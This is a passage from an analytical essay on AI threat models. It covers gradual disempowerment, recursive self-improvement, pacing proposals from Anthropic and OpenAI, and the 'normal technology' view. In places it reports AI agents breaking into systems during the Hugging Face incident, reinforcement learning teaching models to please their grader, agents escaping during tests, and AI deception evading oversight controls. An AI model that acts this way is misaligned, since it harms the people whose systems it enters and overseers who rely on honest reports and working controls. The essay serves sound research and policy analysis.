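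Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to the International Business Times. That put 2026 on course to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. Gradual disempowerment would reduce labour's share, but so would a rise in profits for any other reason, and workers who receive nearly half of all income still have a lot of economic influence.

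Amodei's forecast runs until about 2030, so none of this refutes it. It is also much too early to call the changes disempowerment. The first stage of disempowerment would look like fewer openings for young people, but an ordinary change in technology could have the same effect.

### Who would receive the gains, and who would decide

People could lose their wages without losing their income. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic's rough notes on the paper, points out that AI systems don't own property by default. Their earnings would go to the people who own them, and those people could have AI invest the money well. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. The critic expects wealth to become far more concentrated, but still to be held by people.

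Suppose a country's income is 100 and workers earn half of it. AI then starts doing most of their work. These numbers are invented, and they leave out what citizens earn from anything they own.

| Invented case | Wages | AI tax paid to citizens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| AI does most work, no tax | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| AI does most work, its income taxed at 50% | 5 | 47.5 | 52.5 |

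With the tax, citizens are slightly better off than before, and at 10% growth a year their income would double in about seven years. But as Kulveit and colleagues reply, employers paid the original 50 because they needed the work, whereas the 47.5 depends on the government's willingness to keep paying it. Property rights and taxes both rely on the state, so people would depend on it far more than they do now. Unlike a worker who loses their savings, a pensioner who loses their pension may be unable to earn a living.

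Some researchers doubt that formal ownership guarantees control. For example, Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how it is spent. Other researchers answer that this is a poor example of a gradual loss of power, because Charles I fought Parliament over his powers and was executed, and later kings gave theirs up partly because they knew what had happened to him.

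The objection shows that a rich society could easily afford to look after everyone. It gives less reason to think that ordinary people could still insist on this. For that reason, *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* recommends that governments pass a token tax while they still have an incentive to.

People with money would also remain the main buyers of culture. The critic argues that anyone who fell for harmful AI content would visibly do badly, and that others would copy the people who were flourishing. Kulveit and colleagues reply that culture shapes what buyers want. Even today, anonymous accounts run by people with almost no money can influence the very rich.

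### What aligned AI would advise

The critic finds it hard to see how the heads of the leading governments and AI companies could lose power if their AI systems were honest with them. These leaders would learn that they were heading for disaster, and they are few enough to agree on how to avoid it. The critic guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

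Some researchers also doubt that a world with only partly aligned AI would last. Shulman told Christiano that people with fairly well aligned AI would immediately use it to build better aligned AI and reverse most of the earlier damage. In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commenter argues that *corrigibility* (roughly, an AI's willingness to be corrected) would solve this problem.

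Kulveit and colleagues ask whom the AI would be aligned with. If the US government's systems served the government as an institution, officials might only rubber-stamp the AI's decisions. If the systems served the president personally, the country would be on its way to dictatorship. Leaders might also understand the warning and continue anyway, because they are competing with others who won't stop, or because they would accept AI taking over after they had enjoyed a lifetime of wealth.

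This exchange weakens the claim that everyone would lose their influence. A small group with honest AI and a strong interest in keeping power would probably keep it, but most people could still lose their influence.

The critic also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, arguing that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that well-aligned AI might run things better in ways people would approve of. Whether handing over decisions would be a catastrophe depends partly on whether having a say matters in itself, which studies of labour markets can't settle.

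### Resistance, and the distance from job loss to catastrophe

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and that feedback in their models only makes things worse. Jedlička argues that in practice people interpret events, organise and fight back, sometimes before the technology arrives. Jedlička borrows an image from the history of weapons, in which a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

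This is a serious gap, though Jedlička overstates it a little. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries along the way, and Christiano expected populist pushes for reform, though he thought they would be poorly aimed. Amodei similarly worried that the backlash he saw building in January was often directed at things that weren't real problems, such as data centres' water use. The real disagreement is therefore about whether resistance works, and none of these writers offers much evidence on it. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* complained that it needed more concrete scenarios and more support for its empirical claims.

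Even if Amodei is right about jobs, mass unemployment would not by itself be an existential catastrophe. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, count unemployment that destabilises whole economies among the harms from which societies can generally recover. For the loss to be permanent, people without work would also have to lose their political influence and remain unable, indefinitely, to win it back by voting or protest. A country could lose half its entry-level office jobs and still be a democracy with generous benefits.

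The critic adds that a slow process gives people time to study the problem and respond, with AI's help. This is an advantage over a sudden takeover, but a smaller one if Christiano is right that people will be getting richer and will see no clear point at which to act.

### Signs that the process is under way

In the early stages, labour statistics would show labour's share of income falling for years in many countries while total income grew, and older workers in exposed occupations starting to lose their jobs too. These trends would support Amodei's forecast, but they wouldn't show that anyone had lost political influence.

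Evidence about governments would be more informative. Researchers could check whether policy follows voters' wishes less closely in countries that draw more of their revenue from AI. They could also measure how often officials and managers overrule the AI systems that advise them, and whether those who do so keep their jobs. For culture, they could repeat studies like *Who's in Charge?* to see whether chatbot use is becoming more disempowering. Christiano's example of a warning sign is a military leader who gives an order and finds that it has no effect, but by then it would probably be too late.

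Attempts to change course would be the best test of gradual disempowerment. If a country taxes AI heavily or takes some decisions back from it, and goes on to prosper, its people still have the influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose. The case for their view would be much stronger if several countries tried this with broad public support and each gave up, either because rivals were pulling ahead or because nobody there could still run the economy without AI.

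## AI that builds AI, and change too fast to manage

Gradual disempowerment might take decades, which would give people some time to notice it and respond. They would have much less time if AI took over the research that improves AI, because each system would then help build a better one, which would do the same. Researchers call this *recursive self-improvement*, and a very fast run of it an *intelligence explosion*.

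In this threat model, the speed of AI progress is a danger. Google DeepMind's safety report on its Gemini 3 Pro model describes progress so fast that it "challenges the response time of human oversight and governance". Speed also makes the other threats worse. Safety studies go out of date sooner, and a lead of a few months gives anyone plotting a coup a larger advantage. Small flaws in an AI system's goals could also grow as it builds its successors with less and less human checking.

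### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

AI progress was already exponential before AI did much of the research. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) multiplies three yearly gains. Computing power per dollar grows about 1.5 times, investment in chips grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms make the same computing power about 3 times as effective. Together, these multiply effective computing power by 11.25 a year, which the paper rounds down to 10. Self-improvement acts most directly on the algorithms, since chips also need factories and money. If AI raised the yearly gain from algorithms from 3 times to 9, the total would rise to about 34.

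An intelligence explosion requires the rate of growth to keep rising, not just jump once. Whether it does depends on how much harder the research gets. Suppose the first generation of AI takes 12 months to build, and each generation makes research twice as fast as the one before. If each new generation takes *d* times as much research as the last, it takes *d*/2 times as long to build. The table gives the months needed for five generations, using invented numbers.

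| Invented case | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research gets 1.5 times harder | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| Research gets 2 times harder | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Research gets 2.5 times harder | 12 | 15 | 18.8 | 23.4 | 29.3 |
| 1.5 times harder, plus a fixed 3 months of computing | 12 | 9.8 | 8.1 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| 1.5 times harder, and the computing takes 1.5 times longer each time | 12 | 11.3 | 11.8 | 13.9 | 18.0 |

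In the last two rows, the first 12 months consist of 9 months of research and 3 months of waiting for computers to run experiments and train the model.

In the first row, generations arrive faster and faster without limit. Their times never add up to more than 48 months, however many generations there are, so the model predicts infinitely many generations within four years, which is impossible. Genewein and colleagues call this pattern hyperbolic growth and note that in natural systems some obstacle usually slows it long before that point, turning the curve into an S shape. Nobody knows at what point obstacles would start to slow automated AI research.

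In the second row, AI researchers get twice as fast every year, but new generations arrive no sooner than before. So evidence that AI does a lot of research is not enough to show that progress is speeding up.

The last two rows show how computing time can limit the loop. If every generation needs 3 months of computing, the pace can never exceed one generation every 3 months, which is still four times the original pace. If the computing takes longer each time, progress speeds up briefly and then slows, even though the AI researchers keep improving. Little is known about how fast research gets harder or how much of it has to wait for computers, so the loop alone can't justify confidence in an explosion or rule one out.

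### A century of change in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to do research could produce a century of technological progress in a decade or less. They imagine the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. The Second World War would last about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis, in which the American and Soviet leaders had 13 days to avoid a nuclear war, would be over in 31 hours, though the leaders would still think at their usual speed.

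MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term *grand challenges* for developments that force important, hard-to-reverse decisions. Their examples include new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that AI makes secure, a race to claim resources in space, and digital beings whose interests might count morally. Governments have often taken decades to agree on rules for a single technology. In an intelligence explosion, they would face several of these decisions in quick succession.

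AI could speed up decisions too, and MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to use it for that. But they argue that some challenges can't be delayed, and a decision may be due before AI is good enough to help with it. Early decisions about who controls AI also determine who gets to use its advice later.

A more serious difficulty is that much of the world cannot go ten times as fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, points out that greater intelligence does not let people find out early what a drug does over decades of use, or hold an election before the constitution allows. This makes a uniform tenfold acceleration unlikely. But that is not very comforting, because software, weapon designs and propaganda could speed up greatly while clinical trials, treaties and elections stayed slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse are worried about this gap.

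### Anthropic's figures

*When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, also gives data on how far Anthropic has automated its own work. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that Claude Mythos Preview let people produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Favaro and Clark expect the real figure was somewhat lower, since METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

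Anthropic also tests how well Claude does research. In one test, Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The test suits AI well because it has a fixed goal and a clear score. The speed-up also depends on how inefficient the original code was.

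Another experiment had Claude agents work on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while the agents closed 97%. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* describes the time budgets as similar, but the agents worked in parallel for a total of 800 hours, far more than two people work in a week. Their computing cost only about $18,000, so the result is good evidence that AI can supply a lot of research effort cheaply. It is weaker evidence that AI is the better researcher. People chose the problem and designed the scoring, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

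Choosing what to work on is still mostly a human job. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the models' answers with the researcher's choice. It rated Mythos Preview's answer better 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' answers better only about 20% of the time. The increase to 64% suggests that models are improving, but it doesn't show that AI has better judgement than people.

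Favaro and Clark think AI could speed up progress even if it lacks good judgement. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is good at this kind of work. The argument is reasonable as long as many small improvements remain to be found. If they get harder to find as fast as Claude gets better at finding them, progress continues at the steady pace shown in the second row of the table.

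They also acknowledge *Amdahl's law*, a principle from computing that when one part of a process gets faster, the remaining parts limit how much faster the whole can go. Suppose writing code used to take 40% of the time in AI research (an invented figure) and now goes eight times as fast. The research then takes 0.6 + 0.4/8 = 0.65 of the time it did before, so it is only about 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic has already had this problem, because its engineers could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it.

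Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures. Progress could stall, AI could do most of the work while people set the direction, or AI could build its successors by itself. They think the evidence points to the second. They are least sure how alignment would turn out in the third, where AI systems might solve it, or the rare misalignment in current models might compound across generations until people lose control.

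The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* agrees with the warning but argues that the company understated both the risks and the difficulty of controlling them. Anthropic had said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, "I don’t think it’s a genuine call to slow down". His objection is a fair point about the promise, which requires nothing of Anthropic until someone can verify a pause, but it does not affect the data. Favaro and Clark themselves say that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

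### The case for pacing

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a statement warning that AI development might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. The statement, which Clark reprinted, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei took up the idea in September and called for *pacing*, which means limiting how fast AI abilities grow without stopping development.

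Amodei says he was convinced by the recent acceleration in AI progress, which he attributes mainly to self-improvement, and by the Hugging Face incident. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could build a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) across the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei saw little sense in a pause when others proposed one in 2023, and asked, "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so testing their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do these things, and researchers can learn a lot from how they fail. He now believes an extra year or two for such work, before AI reaches critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk.

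This is a good argument that time for alignment research is worth more now than it was in 2023. It is less convincing about other uses of time. Governments could have spent a pause in 2023 writing laws and working out how to verify an agreement, and Favaro and Clark say earlier arms-control regimes took decades to build.

On 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for US legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay, summarises them as follows:

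- *Risk assessments.* Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents.
- *Testing and auditing.* The government or licensed outsiders would test models and could block both release and internal training.
- *Embedded evaluators.* Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees, as bank supervisors sometimes do.
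- *A speed limit on self-improvement.* Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- *Pacing the frontier.* Once models reached certain levels of ability, companies could not train or deploy them without matching gains in safety and security.

Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

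Anthropic has also taken steps alone, which Amodei calls experiments. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making AI more capable. It has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves its safeguards against misuse. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

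In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait absurdly short. He calculates that if people lose control of AI after six more generations, the waits will have delayed it by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He thinks Anthropic should stop, whatever its competitors do.

His calculation is correct given its assumptions, but it leaves out how a fixed wait affects a loop that is speeding up. A 14-day wait adds at most 4% to the time for a generation that takes a year to build, and at most 47% for one that takes a month. A 90-day wait could turn one month into four. So the rule would slow progress most when progress was fastest. The real effect would be smaller, because the company's previous model could keep doing research during the wait, and a very capable one might make a lot of progress in 90 days.

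Other critics doubt that Amodei is the right person to set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. That is a good reason to let a public agency set the pace, as some of Amodei's principles would. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed law but objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that careful work can make the risks very small. If alignment needs a new idea, extra weeks for testing may help little.

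### Limits on how capable AI becomes

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published a different proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which they call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before each step up in capability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

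This resembles Amodei's fifth principle, but Altman and Brockman have a further reason for it. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". On this view, good alignment test results alone would not justify building an AI that people could not understand. A waiting period does not address that worry, because it delays a company's use of a model without limiting how far ahead of people the model can be.

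Limiting the ability of AI models requires a way to measure it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to each correct next word. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

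Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thinks using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. That would be unfortunate, since reinforcement learning can make a model much better at finishing tasks without making it better at predicting text, and Højmark and colleagues found that it can also teach a model to please its grader. Kaplan's objections apply to perplexity as a measure and don't weaken the case for a limit. Several measures together would be harder to game, though companies would find it harder to agree on the limits.

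### Whether the loop is already running

Amodei says that recursive self-improvement is starting to happen across the industry. A month after his first essay, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating parts of the work, but people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the company's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

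This was not because Google used little AI. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that AI wrote over 75% of the lab's production code. The share of code changes made mostly by AI rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

Several weeks after the report, in an interview that the Financial Times published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, appeared to contradict it by describing self-improvement as a major factor in the company's recent gains. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that "recursive self-improvement" was the newspaper's summary and that the interview included no figure for the effect. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, but they offered different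 trade-offs between speed and depth, so the fast schedule is poor evidence that ability was growing faster. Something may have changed between the report and the interview, but without a number, the remark should count for less than the report.

Anthropic's figures and Google's can both be right. Anthropic mostly measured parts of the process, such as writing code and running well-defined experiments, while Google's index measured the final output. Amdahl's law explains how the parts can improve enormously while the output barely changes. In 2025, for example, Google's AlphaEvolve agent made a key part of Gemini's software 23% faster, which cut total training time by only about 1%.

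End results are better evidence about the loop of AI building AI, so Google's report is the strongest evidence so far, even though it covers only one company and relies on an index that outsiders cannot check. The length of tasks that AI can finish has been growing faster, which supports Amodei's view, but extra spending on computing could produce the same trend. AI is clearly doing much of the work of AI research, but the public evidence does not yet show that this has made overall progress much faster.

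### Measurements that would settle it

The most useful figure would be the amount of computing needed to reach a fixed level of ability, because it separates the effect of better algorithms from the effect of bigger budgets. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that this amount has been falling by a factor of 3 to 6 each year. If the factor rose from 3 to 6 to 12 in successive years while companies kept the number of researchers and the computing for experiments roughly constant, the loop would be speeding up. If it stayed at 3 while AI took over nearly all the work, research would be getting harder as fast as AI was improving.

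Companies could also directly test how much newer models help AI research, which surveys of how productive people feel can't do. They could randomly give some research teams the newest model and others an older one, with equal computing budgets, and compare how much each team improved a model by the end of the trial.

Anthropic's waiting period could provide a rough version of the same test. For two weeks its researchers will work on improving AI without the newest model, and then they will get it. If their results improve sharply from day 15, the loop is strong. Two weeks is probably too short to tell, since research results arrive irregularly, but the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would be much more informative. Embedded evaluators could collect every company's results using the same definitions, which would make reports like Anthropic's and Google's easier to compare.

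## The view that AI is a normal technology

Most of the threat models so far assume that once AI becomes far more capable, huge effects on the world will follow within a few years. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) reject that assumption in *AI as Normal Technology*. They accept that AI will keep getting more capable, but they expect that its effects will take decades and that people will stay in control of it.

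Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can have large effects. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk to AI researchers, Narayanan called AI transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution. Their view is therefore compatible with transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense. They object to treating AI as a separate species that acts for itself and surpasses humans. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates their thesis as a causal claim that AI does good or harm when people deploy it rather than when companies develop it, and that the many steps in between let people shape the result.

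### Fast invention, slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three things that people often lump together as "AI progress". *Invention* produces new methods, such as language models. *Innovation* turns these methods into products. *Adoption* happens when people and organisations start using the products, and the full benefit comes only after they change how they work.

The main precedent for this view is the electric factory. Steam-powered factories had one large engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. When owners replaced the engine with an electric one, they gained very little. Most of the gains came roughly 40 years later, after they had rearranged whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

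Innovation can be slow too. The game-playing program AlphaZero mastered chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice, but their development took more than two decades because mistakes on real roads can kill people, so each round of testing could be only somewhat larger than the last.

An obvious objection to the claim that adoption is slow is that 40% of US adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive and that the 40% includes people who hardly use AI. These are fair criticisms of the comparison, but they don't show that adoption is slow. At Google, the share of code changes made mostly by AI roughly doubled within months. Narayanan would call this early adoption, since he thinks the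 reorganisation of work has not really started, even in software.

Another weakness of the electricity analogy is that AI can help plan the changes needed to adopt it, whereas an electric motor could not help anyone redesign a factory. People would still have to agree to those changes and learn new jobs, so AI's help may shorten the delay without removing it.

### Power, intelligence and control

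People today are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors but can do vastly more, because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that what matters is *power*, the ability to change one's environment, and that intelligence is only one source of it. They would therefore compare AI with people who use AI, not with people working unaided. They expect few real-world tasks to be like chess, where programs are so good that a human partner adds almost nothing. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

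Some evidence already counts against the general claim. In the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, AI often did better alone than with a novice, although the prediction is about trained people. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous writer theahura (2026) argues that the dispute depends entirely on whether AI will eventually do everything people can, because people would then have nothing left to add. theahura sees no task that AI couldn't eventually learn, since companies can pay people to record themselves doing it and train on the recordings.

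This leaves out limits that have nothing to do with ability. A medical trial may need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years, and a court can refuse to let software act as a judge. But limits like the court's last only as long as people want them and can enforce them, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that both conditions will hold.

Narayanan and Kapoor want to control AI mostly with methods that engineers already use. These include audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs, and *least privilege*, the rule that a system gets only the access its task requires. They don't think a person should approve every action, because the person would soon start approving actions without checking them. They also doubt that a badly misaligned system would ever get much authority, because organisations test new systems on minor tasks first. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible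 and it stole them, its owners would shut it down long before they let it run a factory. An AI that only pretended to be safe would pass such tests, but they regard deception as an engineering problem and think AI can help detect it.

The Hugging Face incident is a good test of this part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have triggered an alert before the break-in, which supports the claim that ordinary controls work. However, they expect companies to use such controls because badly controlled AI makes no business sense, and OpenAI, one of the leading companies, had not switched them on. OpenAI was also still testing the agents internally, so the harm came from development, the stage that is least worrying on the normal-technology view.

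### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, then resolved the question with further measurements. They think research could similarly show whether the assumptions behind the takeover argument hold for real AI systems.

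Until then, they want governments to prepare for many kinds of shock, an approach they call *resilience*. Much of it would help under any threat model:

- early-warning systems
- mandatory reporting of incidents
- protection for whistleblowers
- help for defenders who want to use AI

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose *nonproliferation*, or limiting who can have powerful AI, for example through licences, export controls or a ban on models that anyone can download. They think it would be unenforceable, because the knowledge is widespread and training costs keep falling. They also think it would leave many products dependent on a few models, so one flaw could affect them all. Amodei also worries about shared flaws, but he wants to keep advanced chips from China and let the government block unsafe models.

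"AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that wider access to AI could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and recommends proceeding cautiously while staying ready to change course. Repealing a licensing law is easier than reversing the release of a downloadable model, because a government can't recall copies that thousands of people already have.

### How they read the advances of 2026

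In his July talk, Narayanan argued that the year's evidence fitted the framework. His team had tested models that three leading companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. Reliability here covers whether an agent gives consistent results, copes with small changes, detects its own failures, and fails in ways that people can undo. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, so a firm could safely give it those. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on every task, which would make it almost useless without supervision.

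He also used programming as a case study. Writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work, and AI has not reduced the rest, such as working out what customers need and taking responsibility for the result. By Amdahl's law, an engineer would be only 1.5 times as productive even if that third took no time.

His example of translators is less convincing. He said their employment had stayed roughly stable even though AI translation was close to human quality nearly a decade ago, but the 2025 essay listed translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses.

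Narayanan expects AI that improves itself to make the most progress on things that are easy to check, such as speed. He thought language models were nowhere near the great creative leaps of human science. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, which weakens that claim, because finding a proof can take great ingenuity even if checking it is easy. The distinction between what is easy and hard to check still matters for research without a clear score. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected papers by leading AI agents. The agents in Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models did far better, but people had designed the scoring.

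### What they concede, and what would change their minds

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay leaves out military AI, which is central to Forethought's account of coups. They consider bioterrorism a real danger, but not one specific to AI. They also say that one company could become so powerful that its failure "might take down civilization with it". They think that if AI is a normal technology, the most important risks are inequality, mass surveillance, the erosion of democracy and the concentration of power. They expect these to be extremely serious but probably not existential.

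They also say that their predictions describe the median outcome and could be wrong. Rapid adoption of AI in high-stakes tasks would be evidence against the predictions, and so would AI that clearly beat trained forecasters. Their position on self-improving AI is less clear. In 2025 they wrote that the thesis would hold even if AI began improving itself. In 2026, Narayanan said it would hold "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. That is a real concession, because Amodei thinks recursive self-improvement has already started. Narayanan and his colleagues now plan regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended research, partly to get early warning of such a discontinuity.

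### LeCun's objection to language models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta for years, is more sceptical of the technology itself than of its adoption. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argued that larger language models would not be enough to reach human-level intelligence. He thought this would require a *world model*, a component that predicts the consequences of possible actions. He proposed giving a system with this component basic drives that training could not alter, partly to keep its behaviour from drifting in bad directions.

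LeCun's doubt about language models is harder to defend than it was in 2022, because language models can now carry out long cyberattacks in tests. A language model could lack a world model in his sense and still be dangerous. Fixed drives would help against drift, but they wouldn't help if the developers chose the wrong drives.

### The gap between ability and output

The *Remote Labor Index* gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Yet output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew by only 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

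The normal-technology view would predict this. Narayanan and Kapoor have long argued that test scores are a poor guide to economic effects, and electric motors were common for decades before their effect appeared in productivity statistics. People who expect rapid change can point out that the score rose more than 16-fold in about a year, and that the delay may be short. Amodei also expects a delay, but one of a few years.

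A made-up example shows why output might respond late and then quickly. Suppose a project takes a person 10 hours, and checking an AI's attempt takes 2. If the attempt fails, the person does the whole project.

| Success rate | Average hours per project |
|---|---|
| No AI | 10 |
| 2.5% | 11.8 |
| 20% | 10 |
| 41.3% | 7.9 |

Below 20%, using the AI wastes time, so a sensible firm would not adopt it. The model that scored 41.3% came out after the third quarter had ended, so the productivity figure cannot show what firms will do with it. If agents keep scoring this well and output per hour is still growing at about 2% in five years, Narayanan and Kapoor will have a much stronger case.

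Slow adoption also doesn't protect against every threat model. It would delay mass unemployment, gradual disempowerment and robot armies, which all require whole institutions to change. It would not delay a lone attacker with a working exploit or an agent that escapes during a test, because neither needs the economy to reorganise first.

### Warnings as marketing or lobbying

Other critics question the motives of the companies issuing the warnings. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. Compulsory audits, for instance, are a small expense for a giant company but could keep a new competitor out of the market. Warning that a product might endanger the world can also advertise it by making it sound impressive.

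These motives are plausible. Anthropic was preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown, and some warnings require the speaker to give up very little. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote in May, in his newsletter *Import AI* (2026), that slowing down would probably be good if it were possible, and that without worldwide coordination, development would continue at breakneck speed.

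But people outside the companies give similar warnings. Bales is an academic philosopher, and Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban the work that the companies hope to profit from. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast AI progress. The employees who signed July's statement on pacing have mixed motives, since many probably own shares that a slowdown could devalue. So the companies probably didn't invent the danger to sell products. These warnings don't show that the danger is real, though, because many of the people giving them know one another's arguments and could share the same mistake.

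A speaker's motive matters most when outsiders have to take the speaker's word, as with OpenAI's claims about its safeguards. It matters much less when others can check the claims. For example, Anthropic had an obvious interest in making Mythos Preview sound powerful, but AISI's tests supported much of what it said. Motive is irrelevant to an argument whose steps are all public, so Carlsmith's reasoning about incentives is equally good or bad whoever presents it. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) suspect that Amodei, Altman and Musk may have selfish reasons for backing a slowdown, but still warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

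Sceptics face the same kind of attack. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, attributes the popularity of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay mainly to people wanting it to be true. People may want that, but it has no bearing on how long a hospital or an army takes to reorganise its work around AI.

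## How the published lists of risks compare

Several published lists of risks help companies and governments decide which dangers to test for, which to regulate and which to leave to someone else. The lists contain many of the same dangers but divide them differently, and a danger that falls between two categories can easily end up with no one responsible for it.

### Five ways to divide the dangers

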